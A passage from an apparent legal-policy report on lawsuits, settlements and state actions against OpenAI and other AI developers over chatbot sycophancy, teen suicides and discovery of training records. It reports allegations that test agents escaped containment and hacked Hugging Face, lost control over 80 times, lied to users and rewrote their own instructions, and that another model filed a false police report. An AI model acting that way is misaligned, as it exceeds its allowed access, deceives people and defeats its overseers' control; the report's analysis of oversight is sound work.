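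The Soelberg estate's case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, is proceeding separately in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because the estate of Soelberg's mother was already suing in state court. He refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. Hagens Berman, the firm representing Soelberg's estate, correctly describes this as the denial of a motion to dismiss, but the motion concerned which court should hear the dispute. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether Section 230 applies or whether ChatGPT's output is speech.

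A Florida federal court may rule on the speech question sooner. OpenAI has asked it to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow opposes the company's First Amendment defence.

Google also faces litigation over Gemini, its general assistant. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide, sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that Gemini drew his son into a delusion. Google has said that Gemini identified itself as an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. Because Google both trains Gemini and runs the app, the father, unlike Garcia, does not have to prove that the company took part in building someone else's product.

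## What discovery, settlements and court orders can open up

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. It gives the families their best chance of learning what OpenAI rewarded in post-training and what its staff knew when they released GPT-4o. By early December 2026, judges in the chatbot cases had ordered OpenAI to hand over conversations, but no reported order covered its training records.

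### The records worth asking for

In California, a party can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to the dispute or likely to lead to admissible evidence. For a claim about sycophancy, that could include OpenAI's instructions to its raters, the replies they compared and the weight the company gave each reward signal. An expert could use these to check whether raters preferred replies that agreed with a suicidal or deluded user.

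The results of OpenAI's own experiments might be even more useful. The company may already have compared versions of GPT-4o trained with and without a particular reward signal. A party generally has to hand over existing records but does not have to create new ones. The families could therefore demand the results of any such comparison OpenAI ran, but they would struggle to make the company train a new model for them.

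Launch reviews and staff messages can show what people at the company knew. A California jury can award punitive damages only if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and if the defendant is a company, a senior decision-maker must have been involved. A message in which an executive dismissed a warning about suicidal users could matter more to that decision than any dataset. Lawyers for seven of the first eight plaintiffs said in their petition to the Superior Court of California that they expected to question at least 20 company witnesses and collect terabytes of records.

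### Trade secrets and secure rooms

OpenAI can object that its reward data and training methods are trade secrets. California law protects trade secrets in court unless doing so would conceal fraud or cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), plaintiffs suing over a tyre wanted the formula for its rubber. The appeals court held that once a company proves it has a trade secret, the other side must show that it needs the information to prove its case, not just that it would be useful. The plaintiffs did not get the formula.

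The better an expert can prove a defect by comparing two versions of GPT-4o, the more easily OpenAI can argue that the families don't need its reward data. The families' best reply is probably that outside testing cannot show which safer designs OpenAI considered, or why it rejected them.

When a judge orders disclosure, a protective order usually limits who can see the material. EDRM (2026), an organisation concerned with electronic evidence, describes a group of product-liability suits in which the plaintiffs asked for four changes to the court's standard protective order for trade secrets. The judge refused, calling the standard terms "presumptively reasonable".

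Authors and publishers suing OpenAI over copyright have already obtained closely guarded training data through discovery. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes an agreed procedure for inspecting training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. In January 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a dataset it had used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

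These orders suggest that a company cannot keep training data out of a lawsuit just because the data is secret. But a copyright case depends on which texts the company copied, so the dataset was clearly relevant. The books that GPT-4o learned from have little bearing on a suicide, and the families will have to argue separately that reward data is relevant. Even if they succeed, the public and legislators may learn nothing until a lawyer files the material with a motion or shows it to a jury.

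### Testing a model that OpenAI has retired

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so an expert who wants to rerun a conversation as it happened needs the company's cooperation or a court order. California's rules allow a party to test electronic material as well as copy it. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, which should include the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusted).

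OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o, though, so the expert would need the version that answered the plaintiff on the day in question, along with its system prompt and whatever ChatGPT had stored in memory about that person. The GPT-4o that OpenAI continued to sell to other companies would be a poor substitute.

With the weights, an expert could calculate how likely a version of the model was to write the reply in the chat log. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

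P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is all the text the model received before replying, and y₁ to yₙ are the pieces of the reply in order. Any exact reply of a few hundred words is extremely improbable, so the useful figure is the ratio of its probabilities under two versions of the model. If that ratio is 50 for the versions after and before an update, the update made the harmful reply 50 times as likely. The older version might still have written something equally harmful in different words, so the expert would also have to compare samples of replies from both.

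No reported ruling has dealt with expert access to GPT-4o. Law360's *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal judge in a copyright case held that lawyers' prompts and tests were protected work product, even though some results appeared in the complaint. The families' lawyers could therefore run hundreds of tests and publish only the alarming ones, which is a good reason to give more weight to an expert whom OpenAI can cross-examine.

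### The fight over chat logs

Whoever holds the full chat log has an advantage. OpenAI's answer to the Raines relied on what it called a "full reading" of Adam's chat history, Bloomberg Law reported. The estate of Suzanne Adams was in a weaker position because she had never used her son's account. It relied on publicly available conversations, none of which shows her son discussing killing her or himself, and says in its complaint that OpenAI declined to provide the rest, according to Fortune (2025).

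A judge can order chat logs released quickly in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court held a hearing on 13 April and gave OpenAI four days to send the man's chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had suspended the man's account the day before she sued, and Kahn also ordered the company to keep it locked until at least 6 May.

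On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, rejected OpenAI's bid to keep all of a mass shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling came in suits over the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar had killed eight people that February. Corley ordered most of the conversations released on 8 December but held back the parts about making weapons and explosives. The plaintiffs had wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley disagreed, because a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

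OpenAI had also cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that the company had not shown the act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling does not bind the San Francisco court handling the coordinated cases. But if other judges agree with her, OpenAI will find it harder to cite users' privacy as a reason to withhold evidence about ChatGPT.

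One person's log cannot show how often ChatGPT fails. To measure that, the families would need a large sample of conversations, like the one a magistrate judge in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give news publishers in the copyright litigation. That sample was 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025). If OpenAI's 0.05% estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts also held for whole conversations, a sample of that size would include about 10,000 with such signs, enough to estimate a failure rate without relying on OpenAI's tests. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, a commentator named Sag "absolutely" expected similar requests in suits over psychological harm.

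Discovery also exposes the families' private information. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, along with videos, photographs and eulogies, according to Above the Law (2025). The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". A defendant is entitled to look for witnesses who knew about a teenager's state of mind, and his relationships bear on causation and damages. But OpenAI could have asked for the names of his close friends and teachers without asking who attended the memorial. Requests like this give a grieving family a reason to settle before it has seen any of the company's records.

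The early 2026 pause in the coordinated cases also covered discovery motions, although the two sides still had to discuss outstanding requests in good faith. A lawyer who thought OpenAI's response was inadequate could complain to OpenAI but could not yet ask a judge to enforce the request.

### What the Character.AI settlement left unknown

On 7 January 2026 a court filing revealed that Megan Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. CNN's Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described the agreement as "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the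 parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) noted that none of the court documents disclosed the settlement terms. The public did not learn how much the companies paid or whether they promised to change anything. Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors two months earlier, so this change is not evidence of what the settlement required.

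After a settlement like this, the case produces no more evidence. No jury sees the company's records, no witness explains them in open court, and protective orders commonly require the lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents. Garcia had every right to accept. A family sues for its own loss, and nobody can reasonably expect it to spend years in court so that researchers can read a company's test results.

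Lawyers carry some knowledge from one case to the next. Garcia's lawyers told the San Francisco court that the first suit against OpenAI "built in large part on the Character.AI case findings and claims". The coordinated cases are also harder to settle quietly, because OpenAI would have to satisfy dozens of plaintiffs, and the lawyers can use the same depositions for all of them. But a company can still settle first with the plaintiffs who have the strongest evidence.

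### What came out of the social-media cases

The lawsuits accusing social-media companies of addicting children are several years ahead of the chatbot cases and have produced the kind of internal evidence that the ChatGPT plaintiffs want. A brief that became public in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to the plaintiffs, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the study. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. The brief also quoted an employee who called Instagram a drug and its staff pushers.

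An outsider could not have found Project Mercury by examining the Facebook app. OpenAI may or may not have comparable unpublished studies of emotional reliance, and either answer would help a jury decide what the company knew.

Snap and TikTok also settled, on undisclosed terms, shortly before the first trial, as Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) reported. Meta and YouTube went to trial in Los Angeles, and in March 2026 the jury found both negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer-protection law. Neither jury ordered the companies to redesign anything, because juries in such cases decide liability and money, while judges decide on injunctions.

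In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland. Meta settled with about 50 states and territories on 26 August, in the trial's second week, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within a day. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years. About $5.3 billion of that is due only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions and make matching payments. The states published the terms, which would have been hard to keep secret because they are part of a judgment that courts must enforce.

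### Features or the ranking algorithm

Most of those terms concern features. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., muted notifications during school hours, hidden like counts and a ban on cosmetic-procedure filters. Meta must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

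Only one term of the settlement clearly affects the algorithm that decides what users see. It lets teenagers choose a chronological feed that the algorithm does not personalise, and lets parents make that feed the default. The algorithm stays on for everyone else, and no term in the published summaries changes what it is designed to maximise. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law is also suing OpenAI, criticised the settlement for leaving "default algorithms" alone. Jennifer King of Stanford University noted that it also leaves infinite scroll in place, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

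The settlement lets an independent auditor see Meta's internal documents, communications and raw data and question its staff, but only as needed to judge whether Meta has carried out the agreed terms. Those terms barely cover the ranking algorithm, so the auditor may have no reason to examine how it works. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations.

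The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general. Those reports appear to be confidential, although JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says there will be public summaries. The privacy group EPIC notes that the audits last five years, half as long as most of Meta's other obligations.

The settlement also contains something close to a test with a pass mark. Meta must be able, within a year, to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults, and its methods must reach set levels of accuracy. A settlement with OpenAI could include a similar test of how often ChatGPT encourages self-harm in long conversations. OpenAI might have to retrain the model to pass.

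A settlement that copied Meta's terms more literally would probably require time limits, a night-time block and an option to turn off ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT without post-training the way Meta can offer a feed without personalisation, because such a model would be useless to most people and possibly more dangerous. The nearest equivalent is a differently trained model for teenagers, which OpenAI already provides to some extent.

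### How deep a remedy can go

The possible remedies range from a payment, which leaves every decision to the company, to an order to destroy a model. The last column gives my estimate of how likely a court is to order each one if the plaintiff wins and the company does not consent.

| Remedy | What it would change | Chance that a court imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | The cost of causing harm | High |
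| Warnings | What users and parents know | Fairly high |
| Feature changes | Who can use the chatbot, and how | Moderate |
| Independent monitor | Who can see the company's records | Moderate to low |
| Release conditions | When the company may offer a model | Low |
| Model deletion | Whether the model continues to exist | Very low, unless the data was unlawful |

The Raines' original complaint asked for most of the first four. Besides damages, they wanted age verification, parental controls, warnings about dependency, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, refusals that users could not get around, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI could do nearly all of this without retraining anything, though an auditor might find that its filters were not enough. Families in Texas asked for a release condition in their 2024 suit against Character.AI. They wanted the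 app taken offline until the company had fixed it. Some states now want injunctions over self-improving models, which goes well beyond what the families have sought.

Damages can still influence training. If OpenAI repeatedly has to pay damages for harm linked to long conversations, it has a financial reason to train its models to handle them better, and it knows better than a judge how to do so. But it could also save money by settling early or making its terms of use stricter, without making the model safer.

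Judges are wary of orders they would have to supervise for years. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court declined to enforce nursing-home staffing rules through an injunction, partly because monitoring compliance would have burdened the trial court. An order about the reward signals used in training would be much harder to supervise, and OpenAI would replace the model before the judge finished hearing the experts. Requiring a certain result on an agreed test would be more practical than dictating how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI could also object that an order about what its model may write violates the First Amendment.

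Settlements avoid some of these problems because the company agrees to the terms. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports the criticism that parts of Meta's deal would be unconstitutional if a statute had imposed them. That is a fair concern about using lawsuits to make policy, but it also means that a settlement could include terms on testing that a judge would hesitate to order. An attorney general is more likely than a family to insist on such terms, because the state does not need the money to recover from a loss.

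The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has already obtained a testing requirement through a settlement. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for five years. After that, it must assess and test any such system before using it, and stop if it cannot control the risks. The order covers one company's use of a narrow tool, but a condition on releasing a chatbot would have the same structure.

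The FTC has also made companies delete models built on data they should not have had. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. The closest precedent for chatbots came in 2022, when WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled claims that its Kurbo app had collected children's data without parental consent. The company had to delete the data and any algorithms built with it, and pay $1.5 million.

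OpenAI faces similar claims about data. The eight states that sued in October 2026 allege that it collected and used children's data without proper consent, and a mother and her two children have brought a proposed class action over the same issue, as Bernard and Hendrix describe. If a court found that OpenAI had trained on this data unlawfully, the families' difficulty in proving that the model caused a death would not affect this remedy, because the violation would concern the source of the data rather than the model's behavior.

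Deleting a model as widely used as ChatGPT's would be far more disruptive than deleting Kurbo's algorithms, and children's conversations are probably a tiny part of the model's training data, so a judge would look for a narrower remedy. If OpenAI had used the data only in post-training, it could return to the version of the model from before that stage and repeat the later training without the data, which would cost much less than starting again. If the data had gone into a reward model, for example through children's thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI would have to replace the reward model and retrain any chatbot that had learned from it. To decide which remedy was necessary, the court would first need records of what data went into each stage of training.

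## How attorneys general moved from child safety to frontier development

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and can sue a company on behalf of the public. In August 2025, most attorneys general were warning AI companies about chatbots that flirted with children. By November 2026, California's attorney general was suing OpenAI over how it tests experimental models inside the company. Public enforcers have therefore scrutinized training and testing more than the families have, although so far they have mostly made demands and allegations.

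### Why consumer law can reach testing

Most of the state suits against OpenAI rely on consumer-protection laws, which forbid deceptive and unfair business practices. In Florida, a claim or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury. A state can prove deception or unfairness without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in many families' cases.

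A claim of deception can quickly make a company's testing part of the dispute. OpenAI says publicly that it takes care to test its models. If a state says this is false, the two sides have to argue about which tests the company ran, how long they took and what the results were.

But a company can end a deception by dropping the claim instead of making it true. A judge who found only that OpenAI had exaggerated its testing might order it to stop exaggerating. The company could then test as little as before and publish less about it. To change the testing itself, a state has to show that the practice is unfair or dangerous, or negotiate the change in a settlement.

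States can also investigate before they sue. An attorney general can subpoena a company's documents on suspicion of a violation, while a family usually has to file a lawsuit and wait for discovery.

### From flirting to flattery

On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued OpenAI, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies to stop hurting children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) lists the recipients, including frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and makers of companion chatbots such as Chai AI and Nomi AI. The officials were responding to internal documents that allowed Meta's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight, a complaint Meta could largely address by changing its policy.

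In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how their chatbots affect children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its questions included how the companies tested for harmful effects before and after release, and how they made money from users' engagement. The companies had to answer but did not have to change anything.

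In December 2025 a second coalition of attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* names Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia as the leaders and lists 42 signatories in all, including the District of Columbia and three territories. The attorneys general asked the companies to test models for these outputs before release, let independent auditors examine the models, and let outside researchers publish their findings without the company's approval.

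These demands went well beyond product fixes. An age check would not have met them, because sycophancy affects adults as well as children. The letter was not binding, but in it enforcers from both parties cited chatbot harm in asking for pre-deployment testing and outside audits, seven months before any model broke into another company's systems. They wanted tests of how a model talks to people, not of whether it can hack a network or help make a weapon.

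Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* called the complaint a template that other states could adapt to their own laws on consumer protection, privacy and online products for children. The same month, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI take stronger action against nonconsensual sexual images made with its Grok chatbot.

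### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint, which also names Sam Altman as a defendant, contains ten counts. Four rely on the state's consumer-protection law, including one over data from children under 13. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, a design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida blames ChatGPT for suicides, mass shootings, dependence among teenagers and a decline in users' ability to think for themselves.

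Florida repeats the allegation that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week. It also alleges that Altman told OpenAI's president in 2023 that a new model did not need a safety review, citing advice that the company's top lawyer did not recognise. It further alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI systems, but provided only 1–2%. Florida took the last two claims from a *New Yorker* article published in April.

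Florida uses the allegation about computing power to argue that OpenAI neglects safety in general, though the allegation has little to do with how ChatGPT answers a suicidal teenager. In the design-defect count, the state lists human extinction, which OpenAI's own leaders have warned about, among the dangers that it says outweigh ChatGPT's benefits. That is a weak argument about a design defect, because a court would compare designs by the injuries they caused, and this harm has not occurred. But it means that a state had combined chatbot harm with catastrophic risk before the hacking incident that July.

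Florida's explicit demands concern children's data, misleading statements, warnings and money. The state does not ask for a specific order about training or testing, but it does ask the court to forbid every practice that violates the consumer law, and it lists offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" among those practices. Florida has not proposed a definition of "adequate", and a judge who granted the request would have to decide what the word means, because the state's court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids.

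Financial penalties may not put much pressure on OpenAI. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million. That is about 0.02% of the company's value, which is $850 billion according to the complaint. A court could count violations differently, and the state also seeks damages, which could be much larger.

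### The 42-state subpoena

*42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena covers advertising, data collection, the treatment of minors and older people, the design of deep-learning algorithms, and internal safety policies, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI reportedly said it was cooperating.

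The last two topics matter most for training. A demand about algorithm design could cover the reward signals that OpenAI uses in post-training, and one about safety policies could cover the decision to release GPT-4o. The families want much the same records for their lawsuits. If OpenAI gives the states these records, they could learn what the company rewarded and tested long before a jury does, but they might have to keep the records confidential during the investigation.

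### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the incident. All 15 were Republicans. They did not mention children, suicide or sycophancy in the letter.

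They told OpenAI to keep its records of the incident, of any earlier intrusions by its models and of how it makes its evaluations safe. They also wanted it to preserve staff complaints about testing safeguards and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. The letter is not a court order, but it makes OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence harder to dispute, because the company could hardly say afterward that it had not expected a lawsuit.

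The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop prompting models to carry out advanced hacking in internal evaluations "unless and until" it showed that it could run these tests responsibly. The demand concerned internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company. The model involved had not been released, so an age check or a warning would have been irrelevant.

This demand is in tension with the one states made in December 2025. The earlier coalition wanted companies to test more before release, while the later one wanted OpenAI to stop one kind of test until it could contain the model. Developers run hacking evaluations to learn how dangerous a model would be if misused, so a permanent ban would leave OpenAI and the public knowing less about its models. The two demands are compatible if developers make sure they can contain a model before testing it. A law that required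 dangerous-capability tests without specifying how to contain the models could lead to more incidents like the one in July.

Alabama went further than the letter on 24 August, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena over what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

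### Eight suits in one day

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share the same outside lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. All the attorneys general except Arizona's were Republicans. The group was much smaller than the 42 who had sued Meta in 2023.

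The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when it knew they were harmful. They cite its reassurances to parents and the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They also say that the company's nonprofit origins and its pledge of computing power for safety research gave people a false impression of caution. *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* presents Arizona's case in the same terms. The complaints also cover children's data, and Montana brings a claim under its privacy law.

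The states draw on the families' cases for examples of harm. According to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026), Iowa cites parents who say ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide and others who say it told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. The states also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make people dependent on the chatbot. That claim concerns post-training, although the states could also frame it as one about marketing or features.

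The complaints then turn to "rogue" agents. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes allegations that OpenAI's models hacked other companies, lied to users and rewrote their own instructions. In one sentence, Idaho blames the company for lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The legal claim connecting these harms is narrower, that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested its models adequately. The states cite both the teenagers' conversations and the July incident as evidence that the testing was inadequate.

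Iowa also brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state that uses the incident only to show that OpenAI's safety claims were false benefits from it only if that argument succeeds. Iowa's separate count could survive even if the judge decided that OpenAI had described ChatGPT fairly to consumers. But Iowa will have to explain how testing an unreleased model internally broke a law it can enforce. If it relies on consumer law, OpenAI can reply that it had not offered the model to any consumer.

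The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Some also want injunctions over self-improving models, which help build their successors. An injunction could ban using models this way, require a person to approve each step, or require tests before OpenAI uses a new model for its own research. A ban would be hard to justify as a remedy for misleading parents about a chatbot. Requiring tests before internal use would be easier to justify if a court found that OpenAI had misled the public about its testing.

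### OpenAI's answer to the states

OpenAI said its protections for younger users were the best in the industry and that it would keep improving them. Fortune noted that all the incidents in the complaints may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, though the states doubt that the new version is safer. The company also said it was reviewing what it called misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

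Altman had recently told Politico that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI can offer. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark when she announced her suit and replied, "we refuse to accept that". Altman's general point is defensible because people accept some deaths from cars and medicines. But a company normally has to show what it did to reduce the harm, and the states say OpenAI did too little and misled people about it.

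*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reported that OpenAI also said it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This position is convenient for a defendant, but it also gives a company that states have singled out a reason to support testing rules that would bind its competitors. Meta made a similar appeal after it settled with the states in August.

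### California's nuisance suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In September 2025, while reviewing the company's plan to restructure, he and Delaware's attorney general had written to it about young users' deaths. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* starts from a different harm, arguing that OpenAI endangered the public by training and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

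According to the complaint, OpenAI protects its released models with safeguards that it deliberately leaves out or removes during training and experiments. Testers need to see what a model can do without these safeguards, so removing them is not reckless by itself. But it makes the test environment more important, and California says that OpenAI's was flawed and poorly monitored. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped the environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

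According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California has not shown how serious most of these cases were, and OpenAI's October statement suggests that the July incident was by far the worst. Even so, the number makes it harder to treat the July incident as an isolated accident. California also cites similar attacks discovered later, including on foreign government databases with health information.

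Consumer law covers only part of California's case. The state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its precautions, but the test harmed Hugging Face regardless of what OpenAI had told its customers. California therefore also alleges a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a large number of people.

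Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for home use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids. California's claim is closer to an ordinary nuisance than either case, because it concerns something that escaped a company's premises and damaged someone else's property. Florida's nuisance claim is harder to make, because it treats the sale of ChatGPT as the nuisance.

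If California wins, the court can order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger. For a test environment, that might require better isolation, constant monitoring or outside inspection. OpenAI could reply that it has already fixed the problem, so there is nothing to abate. The civil penalties might matter less. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 losses of control would come to at most $200,000 if each counted once. The state could try to count every customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation.

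The complaint also shows the limits of an attorney general's power to investigate. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may have had legitimate objections, such as trade secrets or security. But if California, which has one of the country's largest attorney general's offices, could get only those documents, the 42-state subpoena may not produce reward data or test results either unless a judge intervenes.

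### A suit to stop frontier development

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same San Francisco court, asking it to freeze the development of the most advanced models. The coalition, which LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes as online safety and consumer groups, includes the consumer group Public Citizen and the child-safety group Heat Initiative. It wants to stop systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

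Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July incident and other reported intrusions, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits then quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, noting that Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

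These quotations create a dilemma for the companies, because calling a model safe risks a claim of deception and warning about it gives a plaintiff evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Companies may respond by saying less in public, which would make outside scrutiny harder. A court could reduce that incentive by counting a candid warning in a developer's favour if the developer had also acted on it.

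The nonprofits sued under the same unfair-competition law as California, but they have less power under it. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which the attorney general does not have to do. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this condition if it diverted staff time to counter the practice, so the nonprofits may qualify. They cannot collect damages or civil penalties.

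The nonprofits' bigger problem is finding a law that the companies have broken. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they allege five unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Hacking a company is illegal, but it is much less clear that building a more capable model is. A judge who accepted all the nonprofits' claims about intrusions could order better containment and still refuse to stop development. None of the defendants had filed a response when Bot Mutiny reported the suit on 13 November.

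### The FTC returns

The FTC's new investigation is more adversarial than its 2025 study. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

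Unlike the study, this investigation could end in an enforcement case or a settlement. If the FTC found that a developer had misled customers about safety, it could ask for a testing requirement like the one in its Rite Aid settlement. It would still have to connect an internal test to a practice that deceived or unfairly injured consumers, a difficulty Iowa may also face.

### The actions side by side

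| Date | Who acted | Legal basis | Harm that prompted it | Training or testing | What they sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
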